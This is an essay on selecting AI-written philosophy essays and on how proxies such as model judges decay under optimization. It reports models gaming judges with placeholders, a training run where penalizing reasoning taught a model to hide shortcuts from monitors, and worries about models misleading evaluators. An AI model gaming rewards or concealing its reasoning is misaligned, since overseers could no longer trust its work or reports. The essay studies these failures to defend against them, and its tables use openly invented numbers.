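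If referees could reliably reject weak papers, editors would have less need to ask who wrote them. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Daniel Greco says that the papers he suspects are AI-written go on for pages saying very little or have other serious problems, so he can recommend rejection without mentioning AI. But he would not have noticed a machine-written paper good enough to pass for a person's.

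Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-written referee reports have appeared alongside AI-written articles. Both *Ethics* and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* forbid such reports. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* points out that most referees are overworked and have almost no incentive to write reviews, which makes the rule hard to enforce. When similar models write and review a paper, both may miss the same problems.

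### The same taste at machine speed

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, including academic philosophy. A model asked for a publishable paper has therefore learned partly from writing that referees approved. It is hard to say how much of the referees' taste it has learned, because developers seldom disclose their training data.

Further selection can then happen quickly. A journal that published exactly the top-scoring 5% of submissions would apply log 20, or about 3.0 nats, of optimization pressure. An editor who keeps the best of a thousand drafts applies 5.9 nats, about as much as two rounds of the journal's selection, and can do so in a day. The journal's influence on future authors also has to pass through hiring and teaching, which weakens it and takes years.

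Training makes the difference larger. In the invented example, puzzle-solvers took four academic generations to grow from 20% to 80% of the profession, which is about 80 years at 20 years per generation. If each round of training also doubled the ratio of puzzle papers to others, a model would make the same shift in four rounds. Google DeepMind's small Gemma model acquired its decisive moral style in one run of about 24 hours. Developers could apply the same method to referees' taste, using a judge of accepted and rejected papers like the one Si's team used.

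Human selection is slow partly because referees disagree, journals have different tastes, and some philosophers work on what interests them even if they lose a job over it. Philosophers also have to teach undergraduates, who may ask why the work matters. And debates have time to die out. Dennett recalls that the promising philosophers around J. L. Austin published clever work on ordinary language that their colleagues were ignoring within a few years. A model trained on the journals of that period would have learned to produce more of that work, and a judge model trained on the same journals would have scored it highly.

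## Measuring which proxies fail first

An editor can use a language model to test a proxy for philosophical progress in a few weeks. The editor selects the model's drafts more and more strictly by that proxy, and asks people who took no part in the selection whether the drafts are getting better. Nobody can rerun sixty years of academic philosophy with different referees to find out how well their approval tracked quality.

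### A test with sealed answers

The test needs tasks with an answer key that nobody opens until the end. The editor can reuse the arguments with planted flaws that tested the critics, and ask the model to find the flaws. Other tasks can ask whether a conclusion follows from a complicated set of premises. The editor can also use confusions that philosophers cleared up long ago, such as the inference from "every event has a cause" to "there is one cause of every event", which is as bad as inferring from "everyone has a mother" that one woman is the mother of everyone. The famous examples will be in the model's training data, so the editor should rewrite them about a new subject.

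The model writes 256 answers to each task. The editor chooses one proxy, such as a model judge's approval, and picks the highest-scoring answer from each of five groups, containing 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers. All five groups can come from the same batch, just as Aouad and colleagues estimated the results for every group size from a single pool of answers to each question. A fresh panel then compares each winner with a random answer to the same task, without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one. The editor opens the key identifying the winners only after the panel has chosen.

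The results for 194 arguments with planted flaws might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Best of | Judge's average score (out of 10) | Panel prefers the winner to a random answer | Winner identifies the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 59% | 47% |
| 16 | 7.3 | 64% | 51% |
| 64 | 8.0 | 61% | 42% |
| 256 | 8.6 | 48% | 29% |

The judge's score rises at every step, while the other two measures peak at 16. Each of the panel's percentages has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between 64% and 61% could easily be chance, but the fall from 64% to 48% is too large to be. The judge's score therefore stops being a good proxy somewhere between 16 and 256.

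At 64, the panel still rates the winning answers highly, although they identify the flaw hardly more often than random answers do. If a larger sample confirmed this, it would show that the panel shares some of the judge's mistakes. The editor will have only a panel to rely on for open questions, and the results on the sealed tasks show how far to trust it.

### What the test costs

Suppose the panel really prefers the winners a share p of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling this from a coin toss, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the editor needs about

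n = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. For a 60% preference this gives 194. At ten minutes each, they take about 32 hours. All four steps in the table take 129 hours, or roughly $7,800 if readers earn $60 an hour. A 70% preference needs only 47 comparisons, but a 55% preference needs 783.

An editor who can run only one set of 194 comparisons should compare the best of 256 answers with the best of 16. Comparing the best of 256 with a random answer could be misleading, because quality may have risen and then fallen back to its starting level.

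The formula assumes the comparisons are independent, so ideally each comes from a different task. If the editor instead makes five comparisons on each task, and comparisons on the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 350.

Picking the best of 256 answers is also mild optimization pressure, about 4.5 nats, so a proxy that passes this test can still fail when a developer trains a model on it. To test for that, the developer would save copies of the model at several stages of training and have the panel compare their answers.

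A sealed standard becomes less reliable if people keep consulting it. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and rewarded it when a judge found that an idea matched the one in a real paper. The model learned to write placeholders such as "the answer part". The judge, which could see the paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, compared it with the abstract and gave full marks. To find a better judge, the team developed more than fifty prompts and tested its changes on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. The share of accepted ideas that deserved acceptance rose from 85% to 100%. But the team had chosen the judge by its results on those same examples, so it would probably make some mistakes on new ones.

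### What predicts fast decay

Running the full test on every proxy would take a lot of resources, so it helps to know which are likely to fail early. A proxy should decay quickly if an author can easily produce the rewarded feature without doing better work, or if the judge is weaker than the author and can't see some of the author's mistakes. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, weakening the judge made the author exploit it sooner. A fixed judge makes this worse because a trick that works once will keep working. If failures leave no trace in the text, even a careful reader may not notice that the proxy has failed.

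How the judge's errors are distributed also matters. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and compared the direction in which a training step moves a model under a faulty reward with the direction under the true answers. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the faulty reward pushes the model away from the right answers. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the value stayed at about 1. When they instead reversed 20% by a rule, penalizing the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29, and at 31% it fell to −0.13.

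Each training step combines many problems, so random errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while errors that follow a rule add up. Aouad's team also found that random errors did limited damage. The best achievable gain still grew with the amount of data roughly as their theory predicted, even though about a third of the labels in their noisy data were wrong.

If a judge misreads one argument about punishment and another about embryos, it may do little harm in training, because isolated errors like these can cancel out. It could do a lot of harm if it is consistently biased, for example if it is impressed whenever a critic says that a premise already contains an "ought". In best-of-n selection, even isolated errors can do harm, because the editor picks each winner separately and the errors don't cancel out.

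Shared errors also don't always ruin training immediately. In Wilson's measurements, an ordinary reward model still scored 0.98 even though it favoured certain kinds of answer on every problem. But these measurements come from the start of training, before the model being trained had adapted to the reward.

The table applies these predictors to the main proxies. The entries are judgements, and a particular judge may do better or worse.

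| Proxy | Cheap without quality? | Judge weaker than author? | Judge fixed? | Failure hidden in the text? | Errors shared across tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent novelty | Yes | Often | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Stylistic approval | Yes | Often | Usually | Until someone paraphrases it | Yes |
| Bare consistency | Yes | No, a program can check it | Yes | Yes | Depends on the subject |
| Survival against fixed critics | Partly | More and more, as the author improves | Yes | Partly | Yes, once the author learns the critics' habits |
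| Ratings of specific arguments by informed, changing critics | Less than the others | Less often | No | Partly | Less often |

### A provisional order

Apparent novelty and stylistic approval look most fragile. The evidence on novelty comes from experiments on computer science research, in which judges overrated machine-made ideas and missed copied ones. Real novelty also seems rare. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that AI agents had produced for AI research tasks and, after manual review, counted only three as novel. The agents were trying to get good results rather than be original, so this doesn't show that novelty scores decay, but such rarity makes novelty hard to judge. A judge that recognized all three and wrongly accepted just 10% of the others would call 28 solutions novel and be wrong about 25 of them.

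One experiment, however, suggests that novelty can be useful as an entry requirement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for training methods that make models less sycophantic or less inclined to seek power. In some runs, they could test a method only if a model judge with web search rated it surprising enough. The filter raised the judged novelty of the winning methods, as expected, because the agents could resubmit without limit. The methods also worked better against sycophancy than those from the unfiltered runs, and equally well against power seeking. Novelty determined only which methods could be tested, and a separate test determined the winner. If philosophers found that drafts past such a threshold were at least as good as others, novelty would deserve a higher ranking as an entry requirement.

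Stylistic approval ranks low because all six model reviewers in the rewriting experiments preferred confident wording. Removing style before scoring could change that ranking. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that learns a researcher's taste in ideas and has another model rewrite each idea neutrally before scoring it, so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the score. But the rewriting model stays fixed, so an author might still learn which flourishes survive the rewrite.

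Bare consistency comes next, though the evidence is mixed. It does best in Wilson's experiments, where a model was rewarded for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. At the start of training, this reward moved all five models in the same direction as the true answers did, as far as the team could measure. After 20 steps, however, one model's majority answer was right on only 77.2% of test problems, up from 74.7%, compared with 84.5% for training on the true answers.

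Other experiments show how this reward fails. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement among a model's answers rose quickly while accuracy did not. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards derived from a model's own answers helped models whose earlier training had covered the subject well, but not a Llama model without that training. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse.

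Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. Many philosophical mistakes seem to be shared in this way, but nobody has measured whether they are. The editor could give a model the sealed tasks many times and see whether its wrong answers repeat a few mistakes or are scattered. If they were scattered, consistency might deserve a higher ranking.

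In the experiment, a small Gemma model became more consistent without judging better, which supports the low ranking. However, the model scored its own answers, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* concedes that such a judge may favour what is familiar to it, so a separate judge might produce a different result.

Survival against fixed critics should last longer as a proxy, because a critic can object to a view that is consistently wrong. How much longer depends on the optimization pressure, since fixed critics helped with selection among 50 solutions but not in Kenton's preliminary training runs. For philosophy, this ranking is supported only by argument. The proxy would rank higher if a fresh panel kept approving of the results of a long training run against fixed critics.

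Ratings of specific arguments by informed, changing critics rank last in the order of failure, but this placement has the least experimental support. In the closest evidence, training a critic alongside the author kept the judge reliable for longer, but the judge never changed.

Results from Rahman's team indirectly support rating arguments instead of conclusions. The team trained models on eight mathematics problems. A Llama model reached nearly its maximum reward in 55 steps and gained 11 points on a standard test, while a Qwen model took 302 steps and gained 30. The Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. Rating that reasoning might have revealed the problem. A score that reaches its maximum suspiciously early is also a warning sign, and detecting it doesn't require an answer key.

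The form of the rating may matter too. When Kenton's team showed the judge two solutions side by side, the author learned to exploit it faster than a judge that saw only one. A rating of which of two essays is better could therefore be a worse target than a rating of how far an objection refutes a particular premise. If all the changing critics were models with similar training, replacing one with another might change little. If a test showed that the changing critics' ratings decayed as fast as a fixed judge's, that would reverse the placement.

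### Proofs that a machine can check

Some measures are much harder to forge. Proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and confident prose has no effect on them. They are suited to philosophy's impossibility theorems, which prove that several attractive principles can't all be true.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen gave an example with two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second person read it. The second would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each person may decide whether to read the book if the other doesn't. Then nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, and the second person reading it is better than nobody reading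 it. But both people prefer the prude reading it to the second person reading it. If society should also follow unanimous preferences, each outcome is worse than another, so none is best.

Peter Gammie checked a general version of the theorem in Isabelle in 2008, so there is no real doubt that the principles conflict, but that check doesn't establish whether they describe liberty. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights don't rank outcomes. On his view, the prude's right lets him leave the book closed, and society chooses among the remaining possibilities. If Nozick is right, the proof is still valid, but one of its premises misrepresents what a right is.

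An author rewarded for every verified theorem could exploit this gap by hiding a contradiction inside a single premise, because an impossibility theorem only has to show that its premises contradict one another. The editor can guard against this by removing each premise in turn and asking for an example that satisfies the rest. Sen's theorem passes this check. For example, without the rule about unanimous preferences, society can prefer the second person reading the book to nobody reading it, and nobody reading it to the prude reading it. The check doesn't catch a premise that nobody believes or a known theorem under new names. A reader has to judge those, which brings back the weaknesses of novelty scores and expert ratings.

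Mathematicians are having a related argument about using solved problems to measure understanding. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure because it required new insights, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work. On their account, even a correct and honestly produced proof can lose its value as a sign of understanding.

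In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, disagrees about the goal. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. For the second group, a solution is the goal rather than a proxy for understanding.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) raises further objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities were rewarding the production of papers long before AI companies took an interest.

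Nguyen's point is weaker for philosophy. An engineer can safely use a theorem without understanding its proof, but someone who learns only that Sen's principles conflict still has to decide which one to give up. Making that decision requires understanding what each principle means and why anyone would accept it. A count of verified theorems would measure progress in finding conflicts, which is valuable, but not progress in resolving them.

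### From questions with answers to questions without them

Most of the experiments behind the provisional order used mathematics, programming or machine learning. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to subjects without checkable answers. They expect a model judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones in those subjects.

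The sealed tasks don't fully solve this problem. Philosophers regard a confusion as settled because someone found an explanation that convinces almost everyone, so judges will probably recognize that explanation when they see it. No such explanation exists yet for free will. Planted flaws also include only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. Proxies will therefore probably fail sooner on open questions than the test suggests.

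The proxies could also fail in a different order in philosophy than in mathematics. Testing on questions with known answers is biased against novelty, because an unfamiliar answer to such a question is usually wrong, whereas an open question may be open because nobody has had the necessary idea. Consistency could be a worse proxy in philosophy if wrong answers there are more alike. Fixed critics may also lose more of their value, since a critic in mathematics can calculate a counterexample, while philosophers may disagree about whether a case is a counterexample.

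The editor can check part of this by running the panel's half of the test on questions at three levels of expert disagreement, from nearly settled to open. Comparing the best of 256 with the best of 16 at each level would take about 97 hours per proxy. If the panel comes to prefer the best of 16 as the questions become more disputed, the editor should use a smaller n for free will than the sealed tasks allow. If the panel's preference stays the same at all three levels, either the proxy still works on disputed questions or the panel makes the same mistakes as the judge, and the open questions have no answer key to show which.

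## Deciding what to optimize and what to hold back

An editor with a judge, some critics and a panel of readers has to decide which of them will choose the essays and which will only check the result.

### Whether anyone can avoid optimizing for plausibility

Commenters argued about this choice under *The Cognitive Theoretic Model of the Universe*, a review of a theory of everything by Chris Langan, who works outside academia. The theory is difficult and full of invented terms, and one commenter thought evaluating it was a preview of evaluating complex philosophy written by superintelligent AI. Another, who has a doctorate in programming languages, checked a passage about a "generative grammar" and concluded that it wasn't formal enough to contain a mistake. A defender replied that readers have to understand much of the framework first.

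Wei Dai, who has long written about whether AI systems will be good at philosophy, opposed training them to give answers that sound plausible to people, because he thinks this would make it even harder to tell whether they are competent. People who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take, and Dai gives analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy as examples. A model that learned to satisfy readers from one of these traditions might have satisfied readers from another just as well by giving the opposite view.

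Dai would rather train a model without aiming directly at plausibility, find an independent reason to think it competent, and then use plausibility only to detect errors. Ideally, people would first solve metaphilosophy, working out what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. He guesses in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that this may take at least several decades.

The other commenter asked how else anyone would train an AI, and went through the alternatives:

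- A model could imitate human writing. He expects the answers to be too poor without further optimization, and imitation already favours what people find plausible.
- Developers could reward plausible answers only where people are confident, and hope that the model does equally well elsewhere. That still optimizes plausibility.
- They could reward answers that pass consistency checks, but someone has to decide which answers count as consistent, so this is plausibility of a particular kind.
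- They could make a model truly honest and simply ask it. He doubts that this will be feasible for the first very powerful systems.
- They could train it in an environment where good philosophy helps it succeed at something else. He doesn't know what such an environment would look like, and a model that became competent there might still not give people its best answers.

He added that he also optimizes for plausibility whenever he thinks about ideas, but in his case the person who has the ideas is as capable as the person who judges them. He thinks closing the gap in ability between author and judge would solve some of the main problems.

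Dai and the other commenter would both use plausibility somewhere, but they disagree about whether anything else could show that a model is good at philosophy. Dai has no other evidence yet, though he liked the idea of training models in many environments to see which ones begin to do something like philosophy. Until someone finds such evidence, the other commenter is right that developers need plausibility.

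Developers can still decide how often to use the judge. A training run may use it a million times, while a final test uses it once. But the test also creates optimization pressure if developers keep trying models until one passes. Suppose an incompetent model has a 10% chance of sounding competent enough to pass. A developer who replaces each failed model with another incompetent one has a 65% chance of accepting one within ten attempts. So Dai's plan needs a rule for what happens after a model fails.

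### Judging the process as well as the output

Evidence about how research was produced, which Carlsmith suggests using in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, could partly fill the gap in Dai's plan. Evaluators can judge the process as well as the research itself, and in practice they usually judge both. For example, a patient who can't assess a diagnosis may still know how often later tests have confirmed the doctor's diagnoses.

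For a language model, this means studying how it behaves on tasks that people can evaluate well, and how that behaviour carries over to tasks they evaluate badly. Carlsmith counts philosophy among the tasks people evaluate badly. He also doubts that AI assistance would let typical crowd workers judge new string theory research, so better tools for judging output may not be enough.

An editor could imitate this situation by having developers train a model on philosophical arguments using only first-year students' verdicts, then asking experts to grade the results. If the experts' grades rose along with the students', the model would have learned more than how to please students. If only the students' grades rose, the editor should expect a model trained on experts' verdicts to learn only how to please experts when the questions are too hard for them.

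Carlsmith acknowledges that this evidence has a weak point, because a model that can tell which tasks people can check could work honestly on those and cut corners on the rest. He therefore thinks it especially important to detect models that deliberately mislead their evaluators.

Carlsmith also argues that a concept has to withstand only the optimization a system actually applies to it, not unlimited optimization. So an editor who picks the best of 16 essays can work with a rough idea of a good argument, even if a long training run would expose the flaws in that idea.

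A more basic objection is "garbage in, garbage out". If people don't know how to do some kind of research, a model trained on their judgments may just return their mistakes in better prose. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Clymer replies that graders only need to recognize when a model is improving its beliefs, even if their own opinions are wrong at first. He compares them to sweepers in curling, who brush the ice to guide a moving stone toward the target.

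Developers would score how a model responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Clymer would choose questions that graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. To check the method, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the model predicts later events and discovers later research results.

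Clymer admits that the model might instead learn to make its reasoning look reasonable, and that his plan fails if the model is seriously misaligned from the start. A commenter added that critics who call AI research "slop" mean that it is subtly bad and hard to distinguish from good work. Clymer answered that a model trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, to the extent that people can.

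That last condition matters more in philosophy, because nothing eventually shows who was right about free will the way enrolment figures do for student loans. A philosophical version of Clymer's test could use cases in which an author publicly gave up a thesis because of an objection. The model would read only the original thesis and try to find the objection. An author's retraction is better evidence than a referee's approval, because authors would usually rather keep their theses. But most such cases will be old enough that the model may have read about them.

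### Limits, combinations and new judges

Ending a training run early or generating fewer essays is the simplest precaution, because it can work even if nobody knows what the exploits look like. It often sacrifices little improvement. If the judge makes only ordinary random errors, picking the best of eight essays achieves about 80% of the gain from picking the best of 16.

Limiting the batch size is a bigger drawback if the editor is looking for something rare. If one essay in 1,000 contains an important new idea, a batch of 60 has about a 6% chance of including one. A limit that excludes rare exploits also excludes most rare insights. An editor who wants those insights can generate more essays, but should have people read a random sample instead of letting the judge pick from the whole batch.

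Combining several proxies helps if they fail in different ways. An essay may score well with a model judge because its prose is confident and still contradict itself, which a program can detect. The editor should require a minimum on each proxy instead of adding up the scores, because in a sum a very high score on one could make up for failure on another. Minimums suit apparent novelty and consistency, which seem to be the first proxies to stop being useful when authors aim for high scores.

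However, different proxies can share a blind spot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consistency check, a model judge and a critic each miss 20% of faulty essays. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of faulty essays get past all three. But suppose one faulty essay in ten makes a false assumption that all three miss, such as that responding to reasons is enough for control over one's actions. If each proxy still misses 20% overall and their other misses are independent, 10.1% of faulty essays get through, almost all of them with the shared fault.

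A fourth proxy with the same blind spot would hardly change this figure. Proxies are likely to share a blind spot when they all depend on models trained on similar texts, or on readers with similar training. The other commenter's reply to Dai suggests a deeper reason: each proxy ultimately depends on what seems right to someone. To look for a shared blind spot, the editor can list the planted flaws that every proxy misses. At least one person from a rival school of thought should help write the planted flaws.

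Replacing the judge makes tricks that worked on the old one less useful. It also makes scores harder to compare, since an increase may mean only that the new judge gives higher scores. The editor can correct for this by having both judges score the same 20 old essays. Every new judge needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

### How a held-out check wears out

A held-out check is a test of quality that played no part in training or selection. It stops being held out as soon as someone uses its results to choose between versions.

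Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a prompt for writing essays. For each version, a panel makes 194 comparisons between its essays and ordinary ones. Every version's true win rate is 50%, but the measured rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will seem to win about 57% of the time, and the team may report an improvement that doesn't exist.

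If the versions differ a little, the team gains something, but much less than it appears to. For example, if the true differences have a standard deviation of two points, the winner would appear to lead the average version by 7.7 points, but its real lead would be only 1.8. New comparisons by a panel that took no part in the choice would give an unbiased estimate of the real lead.

Telling the team only whether each version passed or failed reveals less, but the information still accumulates. A team that adjusts its prompt after each of ten such results could end up with any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. In the worst case, this is like picking the highest of 1,024 scores that differ only by chance, which produces an apparent gain of about 3.2 standard deviations.

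People can also make a check less reliable without looking at a score. A panel member may mention at lunch that the essays had too many examples, and an editor may then ask the model for fewer. If the team publishes the test essays with the panel's comments, later models may train on them.

A team can make a check last longer by dividing it up. With 24 readers in three groups of eight, it can open one group's verdicts after the first round of work, another's after the second, and the third group's only for the final claim, but each group gives a less precise answer than all 24 readers would. The team should write down in advance what it will do after each result, because the temptation to look again is strongest after a disappointing one.

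### When a check becomes part of training

In October 2026, Google reported an accident that shows what can happen to a check when it becomes part of training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the reasoning that a model wrote before its answer. This reasoning helps people monitor a model because models often mention in it that they are about to game a test.

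Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so anyone who monitored open discussion of shortcuts would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs reflect the true number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end.

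In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. That suggests the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Penalizing a model for faults, like training it on reviewers' approval, can teach it to hide the faults instead of removing them. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if breaking a rule still increases a model's reward after penalties, more training can make the model better at evading the monitor.

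Suppose developers lower an essay's score whenever the model admits in its reasoning that it has no answer to an objection. They hope for better answers, but the model can avoid the penalty by no longer admitting the problem. The developers would then lose their best way of finding essays with unanswered objections.

When a check outside training finds a fault, developers should look for what rewarded the fault and change that. If essays contain bluffs because the judge rewards a reply to every objection, they can change the judge's instructions and leave the reasoning alone. This is slower than adding a penalty for the fault, and they may not find the cause. If they do train on the check, they need a new check outside training to replace it.

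### A plan for one question

Suppose three editors want to publish six AI-written essays on whether a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian deserves more blame than an equally drunk driver who happens to meet nobody. They have a language model they will not train further, a model judge, two outside critics and eight readers for a final panel. The numbers in this plan are invented, and a team with more time could raise them.

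1. **Agree on a standard.** Before generating anything, the editors write down what an essay must do. It must give a verdict on both drivers, state what its main claim rules out and answer the best argument for the other side. They also choose six further cases and keep them secret from the model. The editors then rate five practice essays separately. If they disagree about which are good even after discussing them, the standard is too vague to select by.

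2. **Test the judge.** The editors give it 40 essays that experts have examined, half of them with a planted flaw. One flawed essay treats our greater anger at the first driver as proof that he deserves more blame. Another assumes that he must have been driving more recklessly, although the question makes the drivers equally drunk. The judge is unfit if it scores flawed essays about as highly as sound ones, or if its scores change when someone rewrites an essay in plainer words. If the critics also miss the flaws that the judge misses, the two share a blind spot.

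3. **Generate 60 essays and stop.** The editors record every prompt and keep every essay, including the failures. One of them reads 20 at random and groups them by main argument. If there are only two or three arguments, the batch offers far less choice than its size suggests, and the prompts should ask for different starting points. A request for "just one more batch" after someone has seen the scores is a sign that the limit isn't holding.

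4. **Remove the weakest essays.** A model rewrites all 60 in the same plain style, and an editor checks that the claims are unchanged. The editors then reject essays that contradict themselves, merely repeat a known argument under new names or give no clear verdict on the secret cases. Suppose 40 remain. If these rule out less on average than the 20 rejected essays, the filter is rewarding vagueness.

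5. **Choose at random from the top.** The judge rates the specific arguments in each remaining essay, since such ratings will probably stay useful longest. The editors take the 12 highest-scoring essays and draw six of them by lot. Keeping 12 of the original 60 applies log 5, or about 1.6 nats, of optimization pressure, compared with 3.1 for taking the single best of 60. If one essay in 100 were an exploit that always got a top score, the single best would be an exploit 45% of the time, but each essay drawn by lot only about 5% of the time. Two editors then read all six slowly. If several rely on the same trick, the judge has a weakness that the test missed.

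6. **Read the model's reasoning without acting on its wording.** An editor looks for places where the model planned to please a judge instead of answering the question, and checks the matching passages in the essay for faults. Nobody tells the model to stop mentioning judges, because it might comply by planning silently. If the reasoning looks clean while the essays keep showing the same faults, it no longer reveals how the model works.

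7. **Allow two rounds of objections.** A different critic attacks each essay in each round, and the model writes one revision per round, so nobody picks the best of several. The editors log what the thesis rules out before and after, and accept "I have no answer to this yet". They should worry if every objection gets a reply while the thesis shrinks, or if the second critic finds serious faults that the first critic should have seen.

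8. **Open the final check once.** Each panel reader compares the six finished essays with six random ones from the original 60, one pair at a time, in the same plain style and without knowing which is which. That makes 48 comparisons, or 24 hours at half an hour each. If they were independent, 32 or more votes for the finished essays would be hard to explain by chance. They are not fully independent, because the same essays and readers recur, so the editors set the bar at 36. With fewer votes, they don't claim that their procedure improved the essays, and with fewer than 24 they publish none of them. The surest sign of trouble is a proposal to fix what the panel disliked and ask the same eight readers again.

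9. **Ask again after a month.** Four of the readers reread the essays they preferred and say whether they still prefer them. If many change their minds, the essays were better at making a first impression than at answering the question, and the editors should use slower readings from the start next time. They publish the essays with the number of drafts, the rounds of revision and both sets of verdicts, so that readers can judge how much selection the essays went through.
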